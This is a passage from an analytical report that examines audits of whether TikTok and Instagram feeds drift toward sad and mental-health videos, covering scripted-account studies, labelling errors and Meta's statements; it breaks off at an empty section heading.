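The UCLA accounts' 45% is lower than either figure, but those accounts saw a tenth as many videos and signalled interest only through watch time, so the gap doesn't show that TikTok holds mental-health videos back. Baumann and colleagues' bots always liked, replayed and followed together, so we can't tell how much each action contributed to their drift. TikTok also removed the bots that were meant to have no interests, so the comparison relies on the early part of each feed and on bots with the other interest. Still, these results can be explained without a special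 mechanism for sadness.

As a feed narrows, its videos seem to become less popular, whatever the subject. Amnesty found that the sad videos TikTok recommended had fewer views than harmless ones. Baumann and colleagues saw a similar pattern for gaming and food, where the videos had fewer likes as the feed moved closer to the bot's interest.

#### Interests compete for space

Some interests take up more of the feed than others, and an interest takes up less when it is paired with a strong one. Baumann and colleagues also ran bots that liked both gaming and food. They estimated that these bots' feeds would be 49% gaming and 18% food in the long run, compared with 53% food for bots that liked only food.

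Pecher and colleagues saw more extreme cases. When accounts began with equal histories of cooking and a divisive topic, relevant videos soon filled about 70% of the feed, and nearly all of them were about cooking. Other accounts began with only the divisive topic but still watched any cooking videos that turned up. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic received very different numbers of videos about it:

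| Divisive topic | Videos received by eight accounts |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth claims | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

The behaviour was the same in all four cases, so the strength of the drift depends on much more than what the account does. Supply may be one reason, but Pecher and colleagues doubted that popularity alone could explain the gap, because hashtags about vaccination and US politics are about equally popular. TikTok may limit recommendations on subjects prone to misinformation.

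TikTok says that it also disperses videos about sadness. If it does, the effect is much weaker than it was for climate change, because mental-health videos took up almost half of the UCLA accounts' feeds. But those accounts showed no interest in other subjects. Amnesty's mixed accounts, which watched mental-health videos along with many other subjects, hardly drifted, perhaps partly because the other subjects competed with mental health, as cooking did with vaccination.

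#### Is mental health harder to get rid of?

The best evidence that mental health differs from other interests comes from real users. The Washington Post collected viewing histories covering 14.8 million videos from nearly 900 people in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025). For each video on a topic, the Post compared how many of the 50 videos before it and the 50 after it were on the same topic. It then averaged the change separately for videos that people had watched almost to the end and videos they had skipped.

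On average, it took 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for one about mental health. If the effects simply add up, a topic holds steady when a user finishes one video for every 1.3 or 2.2 they skip, which is 43% of videos about cats or politics and 31% of those about mental health. Someone who finishes 37% of the videos on each topic would gradually see fewer cat videos and more about mental health.

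The Post also found that watching videos about romantic relationships made mental-health videos more likely to appear. Kentucky_96's feed similarly moved from videos about breakups to videos about depression.

According to InsideHook's *Why Do Some TikTok Topics Linger Longer Than Others?*, skincare, like mental health, was stickier than politics or Taylor Swift in the Post's analysis. The mental health category also included videos about ADHD and autism, so the 2.2 figure isn't specific to sad videos.

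A TikTok spokesperson called the Post's method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the recommendation system works. The method does have a real problem, because the Post observed people whose interests and moods were changing for their own reasons. Someone who finishes a video about depression at the start of a bad week may also search for the subject, or linger on the next five such videos, and the 50 videos that follow will reflect all of that. Researchers could avoid this problem with scripted accounts that build up equal interests in mental health, skincare and cats, then skip videos on all three. They could then count how many videos it takes for each topic to fade.

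Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on a related project, suggests that a topic may persist in a feed if people want it only some of the time. A system trained on such viewers could learn that skipping a video today is weak evidence of what they will want tomorrow, and so keep offering the topic. That would be sensible for skincare, but it would also keep showing despairing videos to someone trying to get away from them.

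## Does Instagram show the same drift?

Instagram probably shows the same drift, but the evidence is much weaker than for TikTok. There seems to be no published Instagram equivalent of the UCLA audit, in which new TikTok accounts followed different rules for lingering on videos for a week and their feeds diverged. The best-known Instagram result, that 97% of recommended videos were harmful, comes from an account that had already viewed such posts. Other tests include a comparison account or follow a feed over time, but they don't count sad videos.

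Instagram has the ingredients of an estimate loop. Its short-video feed, Reels, plays an endless series of videos that the user didn't choose. According to the Molly Rose Foundation's August 2025 report *Pervasive-by-design*, Instagram's owner, Meta, says Reels takes up more than half of the time people spend in the app. Meta also told investors in 2025 that it wanted recommendations to be "more adaptive to what a person is engaging with during their session". This change would make the user estimate respond faster to lingering.

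### The Molly Rose Foundation's two studies

The Molly Rose Foundation is a UK suicide-prevention charity named after Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at the age of 14. Its earlier study, *Preventable yet pervasive* (2023), reports that the coroner's conclusion named both depression and the negative effects of online content. The inquest heard that she had viewed more than 2,000 harmful items on Instagram in the months before her death, and that their volume and severity had increased. As with any real person's viewing history, we can't use that record to separate the estimate loop from the mood loop.

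For the 2025 study, the foundation used accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl in the UK and analysed about 1,600 posts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers collected the most popular posts under hashtags that people often use for suicide, self-harm and depression. The report says this also "trained" the platforms' systems on the accounts' interest. In May and June 2025, the researchers watched 300 Reels and 342 TikTok videos in a row, and judged 97% of the Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos harmful.

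A video counted as harmful if it promoted or glorified suicide or self-harm, or referred to a suicide method. It also counted if it dealt with thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or with intense misery, in a way that could be risky for someone who watches many such videos. According to the report, the foundation and Showrunner Communications analysed the data. The methods section describes no check on whether independent labellers would classify the videos the same way.

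The 2023 study had used a similar procedure with 100 Reels.

| What the Reels contained | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion or glorification of suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% |
| References to suicide methods | 14% | 20% |
| References to suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm | 55% | 44% |
| Intense depression, misery or despair | 99% | 97% |
| Any of these (harmful) | 99% | 97% |

The last two rows are identical, so the headline figure is a count of despairing videos. That makes it more relevant to sad content than the word "harmful" suggests, but the videos are also milder than the word implies, since fewer than half of the Reels in 2025 referred to thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

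The foundation believes that Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta launched in September 2024 with extra restrictions for teenagers, changed the mix of harmful Reels, but chance could also explain the changes. The largest change, an 11-point fall in references to thoughts of suicide or self-harm, would be just under two standard errors even if every video were an independent observation. The videos aren't independent, since the 300 Reels seem to come from a single account.

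Both studies also counted how many of the most popular posts under the chosen hashtags were harmful. On Instagram, 48% of 564 posts were harmful in 2023 and 47% of 460 in 2025. On TikTok, the share rose from 49% to 66%. The 2023 study covered Pinterest only qualitatively, because people there rarely used such hashtags any more. These figures describe what people post and what a search can find, which may be very different from what a feed recommends.

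### Why 97% is not a measure of drift

The foundation measured the feed only after it had trained the account, which was too late to observe a rise in harmful content. Only about nine of the 300 Reels weren't harmful, so the share of harmful Reels must have been close to its maximum when the count began.

Two feeds can reach the same ceiling at very different speeds, and someone who saw them only afterwards couldn't tell which had changed faster. Suppose the platform in the toy model personalises everything and starts with 5% sad videos. If an account is ten times as likely to linger on a sad video as on another, its feed would pass 97% sad videos after three batches of 100. If the account is only one and a half times as likely, that would take 16 batches.

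We also can't conclude from the 97% on Reels and the 47% under the hashtags that Instagram doubled the share of harmful posts, much as TikTok did in Amnesty International's replay test, because the 47% isn't the share among the posts the account watched. The researchers may have spent most of their time on harmful posts, in which case Instagram amplified the share much less than that or not at all.

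Comparing the foundation's TikTok result with UCLA's gives some idea of how much the training matters. About 45% of the videos shown to the UCLA accounts that lingered on mental-health videos were about mental health, while 96% of those shown to the foundation's account were harmful. The studies differ in country, date and labels, but the foundation's account also already had months of related activity. A scripted audit of Reels that relied on lingering alone might therefore find a share well below 97%.

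The account may have sent even stronger signals than that. While studying the apps' features, the researchers found that they could mark harmful videos as interesting on both apps, which was supposed to bring them more such videos for 30 days. If they marked any videos this way before or during the count, the feed was partly responding to an explicit request.

The 97% figure does show that Instagram had no effective limit on how much of this account's feed could be despairing. That is serious for an account registered to a 15-year-old, however quickly the feed reached that level.

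### What a new account receives without lingering

Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, tested nearly the opposite case. They opened new accounts with listed ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. On Instagram they ran only the passive condition, in which an account scrolled through 300 videos and watched each for about 20 seconds, whatever it was about. The account skipped videos that weren't in English and never liked, searched, followed or rewatched.

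One person labelled each video, a second reviewed the videos the first had marked as harmful, and others settled disagreements. Self-harm fell under "mental and behavioural health", a category that also covers eating disorders and dangerous challenges.

| Platform | Share in this category, age 13 | Share in this category, age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| TikTok | 1.7% | 0.7% |
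| YouTube | 5.5% | 3.3% |

Nearly all of the Instagram videos in this category were mild. The difference between the two ages is about eight videos out of 300 per account versus two or three, so it may be due to chance.

Eltaher and colleagues' accounts showed no interest in sad content, so their results can serve as a rough baseline for the foundation's study, which had none. The labels are too different to conclude that training raises the share from 3% to 97%. A video of someone crying about being lonely could count for the foundation but not for Eltaher and colleagues, who looked for content that encourages self-harm. But labels alone are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so Instagram had very probably personalised the foundation's feed to what the account had done. The comparison doesn't show how quickly this happened or which actions Instagram responded to.

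### "Struggling" teenagers on three platforms

The best comparison that includes Instagram comes from a dataset that Martin Hilbert and others collected in April and May 2023. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) describes how they created 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok and had them behave like 8-year-olds, ordinary 16-year-olds or struggling 16-year-olds. They also varied gender and race within each group, which made 12 conditions. They collected recommendations at three points in time, and 32 people labelled the content.

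In *#BigTech @Minors* (Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues, 2025), the struggling profiles received over 70% more distressing content than the other 16-year-old profiles, and over 30% more content that was problematic for children, such as violence or nudity. The platforms adjusted their recommendations to the profiles' behaviour after one session. Because the ordinary 16-year-old profiles provide a baseline, this is much better evidence of personalisation than the foundation's 97% figure.

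"Over 70% more" is a relative increase, however. If 10% of the ordinary profiles' recommendations were distressing, about 17% of the struggling profiles' would be, so most of what they saw would still not be distressing. "Distressing" also covered more than sad videos. It included videos that prompt viewers to compare themselves with others or imply that something is wrong with them.

The 70% figure also combines the three platforms. Half of the dataset's 7,920 items came from TikTok and only a quarter (1,980) from Instagram, so a large effect on TikTok could produce most of the increase even if Instagram hardly responded. The dataset also averages 20 items per profile, which makes it better suited to comparing groups than to tracing how any one feed changed.

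### How quickly Reels responds to watch time

Laura Edelson, the Northeastern computer scientist who worked with the Washington Post, recorded how Reels changed minute by minute. *Teen Experiences on Social Media* describes how she manually operated new Instagram and TikTok accounts as two invented users, aged 13 and 23. During the test, she followed nobody and never searched. She signaled interest only by watching sexually suggestive videos to the end and scrolling quickly past others.

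She scored videos from 0 (not suggestive) to 2 (explicit) and averaged the scores over time. In the first 40 minutes on Reels, the adult account averaged 1.5 and the teenage account 1.35. On TikTok they averaged 0.54 and 0.05. The most explicit kind of video appeared on both Reels accounts by the third minute and regularly before the tenth. After that, the feeds fluctuated around a fairly steady level.

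This looks like a fast estimate loop on Instagram, driven by watch time alone. But Edelson had no baseline account that ignored suggestive videos, and her measure exaggerates their share of the feed because she weighted videos by viewing time and watched the suggestive ones for longer. If half the videos in a feed are suggestive, and someone watches those for 20 seconds each and the others for two, suggestive videos will fill 91% of the viewing time. The gap between Reels and TikTok is more reliable, because she followed the same rule on both. She also reports that this pair of tests was typical of others she ran.

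The results from the teenage TikTok account suggest that a filter can stop an estimate loop before it starts, by leaving the account almost nothing to linger on. Instagram could filter sad videos the same way, but they are harder to define than nudity, and many are harmless on their own.

### Meta's replies and its Teen Accounts

The Molly Rose Foundation's 2023 report quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who had responded to examples of harmful content from the project before the report was published. He told the BBC that "you will always be able to scour any platform" and find objectionable images, and that people of good faith disagree about where to draw the line. His first point is a fair answer to a handful of bad examples, but not to a feed in which 99 of 100 consecutive recommendations were harmful by the foundation's definition. His second point is stronger,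 because almost all of those videos counted as harmful for their despairing themes and far fewer for promoting self-harm.

Galvin reported in *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens* that Meta called the 2025 study's method "limited" and pointed to the protections in Teen Accounts. TikTok said the findings didn't reflect real people's experience, "which the report admits". The foundation does say it didn't try to imitate how teenagers use the apps. This limits what we can infer from the 97% figure about a typical teenager, but an account registered to a 15-year-old should have had the protections Meta cited.

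Meta has since changed those protections. It says the default setting will limit teenagers to the kind of content they would see in an age-appropriate film, and that under-18s need a parent's permission to turn it off. Meta also uses AI to find teenagers who have registered as adults. The foundation's count from mid-2025 predates the newer setting, so it can't be used to judge how well that setting works.

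Two larger tests of Instagram's safety features don't answer that question either. In September 2025, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and several organisations, including the foundation, published a review of 47 tools for teenagers. According to Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals*, fewer than one in five worked fully, and 64% were largely ineffective or no longer existed. Meta said the review misrepresented its efforts, TribLive reported. WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says* explains that the review covered the app's design and left out the content Instagram recommends. For example, one test checked whether a warning appeared before a user posted a hurtful comment.

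A follow-up by Edelson, Béjar and others ran from December 2025 to June 2026 and covered four platforms. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 20 of the 29 safety features they tested on Instagram failed. The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026) reports that The New York Times replicated many of the findings. These failures are a reason not to take Meta's description of Teen Accounts on trust, but they don't show whether a Teen Account's Reels feed drifts when someone lingers on sad videos.

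A smaller test did look at what Teen Accounts recommend. Accountable Tech's *Instagram Teen Accounts recommend body shaming, hateful and sexual content* reports that four out of five participants felt negative and overwhelmed by the recommended content. This effect on mood is one part of the mood loop, and because the test didn't exclude that loop, it can't isolate the estimate loop.

In a 2026 agreement with US attorneys general, Meta promised to keep evaluating how often teenagers encounter potentially harmful experiences. Those evaluations could reveal drift only if Meta published how exposure varies between accounts and how it changes over time. An average could hide drift that affects few teenagers. If 1% of them had feeds that were 97% despairing videos and the rest saw none, the average share across all feeds would be about 1%.

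### Why there is less evidence for Instagram

Eltaher and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier studies of harmful videos had largely left out Instagram. One reason may be that TikTok is simpler to test. Most of what TikTok users see comes through one feed, while Instagram recommends content on Reels, the home feed and a Discover page, and also has Stories and search. In the Hilbert dataset, only 810 of the 1,980 Instagram items were short videos. The Molly Rose Foundation found harmful content in several of these parts of the app, but most often on Reels, so testing one part isn't enough to judge the whole app.

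What a user engages with in one part of Instagram may also affect what another part recommends. In the foundation's 2023 study, the researchers had engaged with suicide, self-harm and depression posts elsewhere on Instagram before they counted the Reels. To isolate the effect of lingering on Reels, an auditor has to avoid using the rest of the app, which makes the account less like a real user's.

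Followed accounts also complicate the picture, because Instagram's home feed mixes their posts with recommendations, and a user can fill it with sad posts by choosing whom to follow. Edelson avoided this by having her test accounts follow nobody, but a teenager who follows classmates and a few creators gives Instagram information that those accounts didn't.

A scripted audit of Instagram is still possible. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes one that ran for seven weeks before the German election of February 2025. Software recorded what Instagram sent to the browser, and a language model labelled it. Researchers could use a similar setup to compare new accounts that follow nobody and linger only on sad Reels with baseline accounts that don't. They could then repeat the test with accounts that follow ordinary friends and creators, to see whether those connections slow the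 drift or only add to what the account sees.

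## How closely do scripted accounts resemble distressed people?

Scripted accounts don't behave like real users, as TikTok has complained in response to many of these audits. Some of the differences lead the audits to overstate drift and others lead them to understate it, so the audits don't necessarily exaggerate.

### Does the result follow from the instructions?

An audit can measure how many more sad videos a bot receives after lingering on them. The finding that it receives more would be circular on its own, since researchers programmed the bot to linger on such videos, but those instructions don't determine the size of the increase. Under the same rule, Pecher and colleagues' accounts received thousands of videos about US politics but only six about climate change. Sad videos could also have made up only a few percent of the feed.

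Passive baseline accounts show how much of a feed's content depends on lingering. In the UCLA audit, mental-health videos filled 45% of the lingering accounts' feeds, and comparison with the passive accounts shows that at least 25 percentage points of that came from lingering. Amnesty International's replay test instead compared TikTok's recommendations with the replayed history, and found a larger share of sad videos in the recommendations.

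In the UCLA audit, the same classifier decided which videos the accounts lingered on and which ones the researchers counted. If it wrongly flags a video, the account lingers on it, TikTok can respond by sending more like it, and the researchers may count those too. Baseline accounts don't fully correct for this, because they don't linger on the mislabelled videos and so don't prompt TikTok to send more. Researchers could fix this by having people who don't know the accounts' rules label the finished feeds.

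### Which differences exaggerate drift, and which hide it?

| How scripts differ from people | Likely effect on the measured drift |
|---|---|
| They never break their rule | Too much |
| They have only one interest | Too much |
| They start with no history | Too fast, unless the person's history is already sad |
| They never tire of the subject | Too lasting |
| They rarely like or follow | Probably too little |
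| They watch for only a few minutes a day | Too little |
| They misread some videos and pause on all of them | Too little |

Unlike a scripted account, a person may let an irrelevant video play while replying to a message, or skip a sad one because the bus has arrived. These lapses make it harder for the platform to infer what the person prefers. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok profiles minors and advertises to them, lists two more limitations. Each of its accounts had a single interest, while real adolescents have several that overlap, and new accounts may not show how the system treats someone with a longer history. For example, months of watching football videos would probably slow the drift toward sad content.

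A person can reverse the drift by tiring of a subject, which a script never does. In the toy model, if a viewer whose feed has reached 58% sad videos starts lingering on everything equally, the share falls to 31% after two batches and 14% after five. However, the Washington Post's data suggest that mental-health videos fade more slowly than most subjects.

However, people also like videos and follow creators, which most of these scripts avoid. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, examined the first 1,000 videos in the donated viewing histories of 220 TikTok users. They counted a video as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one that the user had recently liked or watched to the end. By this measure, TikTok personalised just over half of the users' videos, compared with 31% for five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed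 at random. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, 20% still counted as personalised, so the true figure for people is probably between 30% and 50%.

The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the quarter with the least personalised. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation. But their measure labels a video as personalised partly because the user liked or followed something similar, so people who like many videos score higher almost automatically. The comparison between people and bots is also indirect, since a random bot's actions don't reflect any interests. The comparison does show that a real person's feed can be highly personalised even though people watch inconsistently.

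People also watch for much longer than scripted accounts do. In a study of 800 American users by the Washington Post and its research partners, light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 over five months, and heavy users stayed at around four hours (Gallagher, 2025, *When TikTok Time Adds Up*). A UCLA account that lingered on mental-health videos watched its feed for only about 12 minutes a day. Its total for the week was less than an hour and a half, so it gave TikTok less evidence than a heavy user gives in one day.

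Other differences could push the results either way. Kaplan and colleagues point out that earlier audits mainly used TikTok's website, while their own used the phone app. Platforms may also treat suspected bots differently. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts before the audit finished and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the test there.

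A script represents one possible viewer, and some real viewers will send TikTok stronger signals. Saffari and Pierri's scripted accounts paused for no more than a second between scrolls, and a teenager who lingered on harmful videos could easily receive more of them. They recommend reading their results as "upper-bound claims" about what the algorithm can serve under simple rules, which is too strong even for their own audit.

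### What do labelling errors do to a percentage?

Most recent audits use a language model to label thousands of videos, and those labels are often wrong. Jamie and colleagues compared their classifier's labels with one person's labels for 100 videos. The classifier, which was instructed to include a video when in doubt, found every video about mental health (100% recall), but only 63% of the videos it flagged were on that topic (its precision). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77% for mental health videos and 64.5% for potentially harmful ones.

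Saffari and Pierri's model scored 0.42 on Cohen's kappa against labels that two native speakers per country had agreed on. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can't be compared directly with F1, but Saffari and Pierri also give the underlying counts. Of 290 videos, people judged 100 harmful. The model found 52 of these and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 190. That gives an F1 score of 59%, slightly below UCLA's score for harm.

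To see how such errors change a result, let $t$ be the true share of a category, $a$ the fraction of those videos that the classifier finds, and $f$ the fraction of other videos that it wrongly flags. The measured share is

$$m = at + f(1-t)$$

For Saffari and Pierri's model, $a$ is 0.52 and $f$ is 24 out of 190, or about 0.13. For UCLA's mental-health label, $a$ is 1, and $f$ can be estimated from the whole audit. The classifier flagged about 25% of all videos. If 63% of those flags were right, 16% of all videos were about mental health and 9% were false alarms. Dividing that 9% by the 84% of videos that weren't about mental health gives an $f$ of about 0.11.

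| True share | Measured with UCLA's error rates | Measured with Saffari and Pierri's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 45% | 51% | 30% |

Both classifiers triple the measured share in the 5% feed, because most of its videos are irrelevant and some are flagged by mistake. In the 45% feed, UCLA's classifier overstates the share because it catches every relevant video and flags some others, while Saffari and Pierri's understates it because it misses almost half of the harmful videos. The measured gap between the two feeds shrinks from 40 points to 36 with UCLA's error rates and to about 16 with Saffari and Pierri's.

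The formula can also estimate the true share from the measured one. For the lingering accounts, a measured 45% would mean a true share of about 38%. For the passive accounts, 16–20% would mean 6–10%, and for the avoiding accounts, 11–13% would mean between zero and 2%. Nearly all of the videos that seemed to persist in the avoiding accounts' feeds after the first day's searches could therefore be false positives.

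These corrections are rough. A sample of 100 videos would contain only about 25 flagged ones, so $f$ could plausibly be from 6% to 16%. Jamie and colleagues argue that comparisons between their groups should remain valid as long as the error rates are similar in each. They may not be, because a feed full of breakup and loneliness videos contains more borderline videos than one full of dancing. But even if only 63% of the flags in the lingering accounts' feeds were right, the true share would still be 28%, higher than the passive accounts' uncorrected share. The labelling errors therefore make the exact percentages uncertain without casting doubt on the drift.

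The same errors also affected the accounts' behaviour. The UCLA accounts that were supposed to linger only on mental-health videos would have lingered on about one in nine irrelevant videos. The classifier failed at least once in 29% of the sessions that relied on it, and when it failed, the account moved on after about seven seconds by default. Both problems weakened the signal to TikTok and probably reduced the drift.

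A better classifier would still leave some uncertainty about harm, because people also disagree about which videos are harmful. Saffari and Pierri's pairs of native speakers agreed on 80% of the videos before discussing their answers, a kappa of 0.54. The kappa for France was only 0.42. When Saffari and Pierri corrected their results for each country's error rates, Italian accounts still had the most harmful feeds at ages 13, 16 and 19, but France overtook Italy at age 40.

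### How long does a finding stay valid?

Mosnar and colleagues spent five months trying to repeat two earlier TikTok audits and part of a third. One team's published code was incomplete, and another's was no longer accessible. Without the videos that the original bots had seen, they could not tell whether TikTok's algorithm had changed or only what people were posting. TikTok also changed its website several times during the work, and they had to adapt their code each time.

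Researchers ran their own version of the two main audits in early 2025, more than three and a half years after the older one, by Boeker and Urman. Both earlier teams had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in the new tests watching videos had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed, but the earlier method also had a flaw, because some bots had watched a smaller share of each video on their chosen subject than of other videos. About 36% of the videos in the new tests matched the bots' interests, which is within the 30–50% range that Vombatkere and colleagues reported.

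The results also depended on the choice of measure. Personalised feeds usually contain less popular videos, so Mosnar and colleagues first looked for a fall in view counts. When bots watched randomly chosen videos for longer, view counts fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for the control accounts, which suggested that watching made the feed less personal. When the researchers compared hashtags instead, watching was the strongest signal. Any measured share of a feed also depends on whether advertisements and livestreams are counted, since about one item in four was an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream.

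This is a good reason not to treat 45% as a constant, or to read a trend into audits from different years. The basic finding, that lingering on sad or mental-health videos brings more of them, has held up better. The Wall Street Journal, Amnesty International and UCLA all found this between 2021 and 2026, using different code and labels.

The American results may now become outdated sooner. UCLA collected its data in the first week of January 2026, before a group of investors led by Oracle's Larry Ellison took over TikTok's US business. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and that the new company will retrain it on Americans' data. A TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the takeover. Benjamin Guinaudeau, a professor at Université Laval who studied the transition,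 said outsiders can't verify such statements.

Retraining could change how strongly the feed responds to lingering, but the estimate loop would remain unless TikTok also stopped learning from what people watch. Repeating the UCLA audit would show how much had changed, but only if baseline accounts ran at the same time. Around the takeover, a data-centre outage cut views of every kind of post that Guinaudeau and his colleagues examined, and many users took this for political censorship.

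### What do real people's feeds contain?

One of the nearly 900 histories donated to the Washington Post came from a 35-year-old woman who had watched videos about ADHD for two years and then tried to get rid of them by scrolling past. About one in 11 of her videos was about mental health, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is far below the 45% in the lingering accounts' feeds and close to the 11–13% in those of the avoiding accounts, which also tried to skip the subject. The labels differ, though, and hers is a single case. At 20 seconds per video, one in 11 would still be about 16 mental-health videos an hour, and she watched for more than an hour on many days.

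The inquest into Molly Russell's death shows the same difference between a share and a count. The Independent reports that she saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and 2,100 of them related to depression, self-harm or suicide. That is 13%, or between 11 and 12 posts a day. The figure covers only posts she responded to, so it doesn't show what share of her feed was related to these subjects.

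Surveys cover many more people. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,825 people aged 13 to 17 in UK schools. In the previous week, 34% had seen what the foundation calls high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, including 57% of those with low wellbeing and 15% of those with high wellbeing. These percentages count everyone who saw at least one such post, so they don't show how much of this content each teenager saw.

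The survey does suggest that exposure is concentrated among some teenagers. If every teenager saw 1,000 posts a week and high-risk posts were spread evenly at random, only about one post in 2,400 would have to be high-risk for 34% to see at least one, and practically nobody would see ten. In fact, depending on the type of content, 11–22% of those who had seen it had seen it at least ten times on a single platform. Some teenagers watch far more than others, but that alone could hardly explain so much repetition. Drifting feeds could explain it, but so could teenagers searching for such posts or following people who share them.

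For each theme, about three-fifths of those who had seen such content remembered seeing it in a recommended feed. TikTok accounted for much more of the exposure than Instagram, and the difference wasn't only due to time spent on the app. Among teenagers who used each app for 30 to 120 minutes a day, 30% of TikTok users had seen high-risk content, compared with 13% of Instagram users. All these figures rely on memory, and teenagers who feel low may notice or remember such posts more.

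### How can 0.35% and 45% both be right?

In March 2026, a Meta data scientist told a New Mexico jury that content banned under the company's rules makes up 0.35% of what teenagers see on Instagram (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram*). The jury later agreed with the state that Meta had made false or misleading statements (DRG News, 2026). But the 0.35% could be accurate without contradicting any of the audits, even if the 45% had come from Instagram rather than TikTok.

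According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, Meta gets the 0.35% by estimating the number of views of posts that break its rules and dividing it by all views. A video of someone crying about being lonely usually breaks no rule, so a feed could consist entirely of such videos and add nothing to the 0.35%.

The other reason is that an average over all teenagers includes the many who never linger on sad videos, while an audit measures what happens to an account that does.

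Even for banned content, a few feeds could be extreme while the average stays low. If all of the 0.35% came from feeds in which 45% of the posts broke the rules, those feeds would make up about 0.8% of teenagers' viewing. That would be roughly one teenager in 130 if everyone watched equally. Nothing in the testimony suggests that banned posts are this concentrated.

Even when banned posts make up a small share of views, a much larger share of people can see them. At a rate of 0.35%, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week would see three or four banned posts. In a survey by Meta, about 8% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, according to Tech Digest's *1 in 5 teens report unwanted nudity on instagram report*.

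Meta has compared the real feeds of different groups of teenagers, though for another kind of content. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study of posts that prominently showed or judged people's bodies, or related to disordered eating. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then sampled what they had seen on Instagram over three months. According to 段智恆's summary of the Reuters report for the Taiwanese news site cnyes, these posts made up 10.5% of the content seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 3.3% of the content seen by the others.

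If the comparison group included all the other participants, the average was about 4.7%, less than half the vulnerable group's figure. Instagram doesn't ban such posts, so a figure like 0.35% would not include them. Meta's researchers stressed that the study showed only a correlation, and that some of the teenagers may have looked for these posts themselves.

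## What can an account with no mood reveal about people who have one?

In Meta's study of vulnerable teenagers, moods and feeds both varied, so the study couldn't show which had influenced the other. Scripted accounts have no mood, so their drift shows that the estimate loop alone can fill a feed with sad videos. People often draw one of two opposite conclusions from this, and both overstate what the audits show.

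The audits used scripts, so they can't provide evidence that the feed causes depression. They counted videos and didn't measure how viewers felt after watching them. To cause depression, the videos would have to lower people's moods deeply and for long enough to amount to an illness.

The audits show that the algorithm alone can cause the drift, but they don't rule out mood as a second cause. If anything, they make a mood loop more plausible, because such a loop works only if the feed responds to changes in what someone lingers on. In the UCLA audit by Jamie and colleagues, the feeds responded strongly and quickly. The lingering accounts' share of mental-health videos rose for several days before levelling off, while the other accounts' share fell sharply on the second day, after the opening searches. A person whose low mood made them linger as the first group did could therefore have a very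 different feed within a week.

The audits don't show whether feeds change people's moods, or whether moods change how long people linger by anything like that much. A feed could make someone sadder without changing what they linger on, which would be harmful even though their mood wasn't affecting the feed in turn. Someone else might find sad videos comforting and linger on more of them, so the feed would drift further toward sad content while they felt better.

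### Comparing a person with a script

Researchers could measure how a person's changing behaviour affects their feed by comparing it with the feed of a script that starts with the same viewing history. Suppose they record Jodie's viewing for two weeks, estimate how likely she is to linger on each kind of video, and copy her account by replaying its history. Jodie then keeps using the original account while a script runs the copy using those probabilities over the same period. If the two feeds differ by more than the feeds of two identical scripts do, the difference comes from changes in Jodie's behaviour.

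The toy model can illustrate the size of the gap. As before, $r$ is how many times more likely a viewer is to linger on a sad video than on another video. The script's $r$ stays the same, while the person's changes once and then stays at its new value.

| Viewer | Script's $r$ | Person's new $r$ | Script's feed settles near | Person's feed settles near | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jodie, strongly drawn to sad videos | 3 | 4 | 58% | 62% | +4 points |
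| A mildly interested viewer | 1.2 | 1.6 | 9% | 30% | +21 points |
| A viewer who gets bored | 3 | 2 | 58% | 45% | −13 points |

Jodie and the mildly interested viewer both become a third more inclined to linger on sad videos, but the gap is about five times as large for the mildly interested viewer. Jodie's feed was already close to its ceiling, while the other viewer's preference crossed the level at which drift takes off. The wider gap also opens slowly, since that feed reaches only 25% after ten batches. Researchers who recruited only people who already watched a lot of sad videos, or who stopped after a few days, could find almost no gap and wrongly conclude that mood hardly matters.

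Jodie's gap would also be hard to detect. With 200 videos counted in each feed, and identical accounts typically varying by 4 points, a single pair's gap would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. Researchers would need 20 to 30 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a gap like hers, even if everyone changed by the same amount. Running several copies of each account would reduce the noise on the script's side but not on Jodie's, because she can't be copied. Researchers should report individual gaps as well as the average. The average of Jodie's gap and the bored viewer's is negative, which would hide that Jodie's feed had become sadder than her script's.

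#### What else could open a gap

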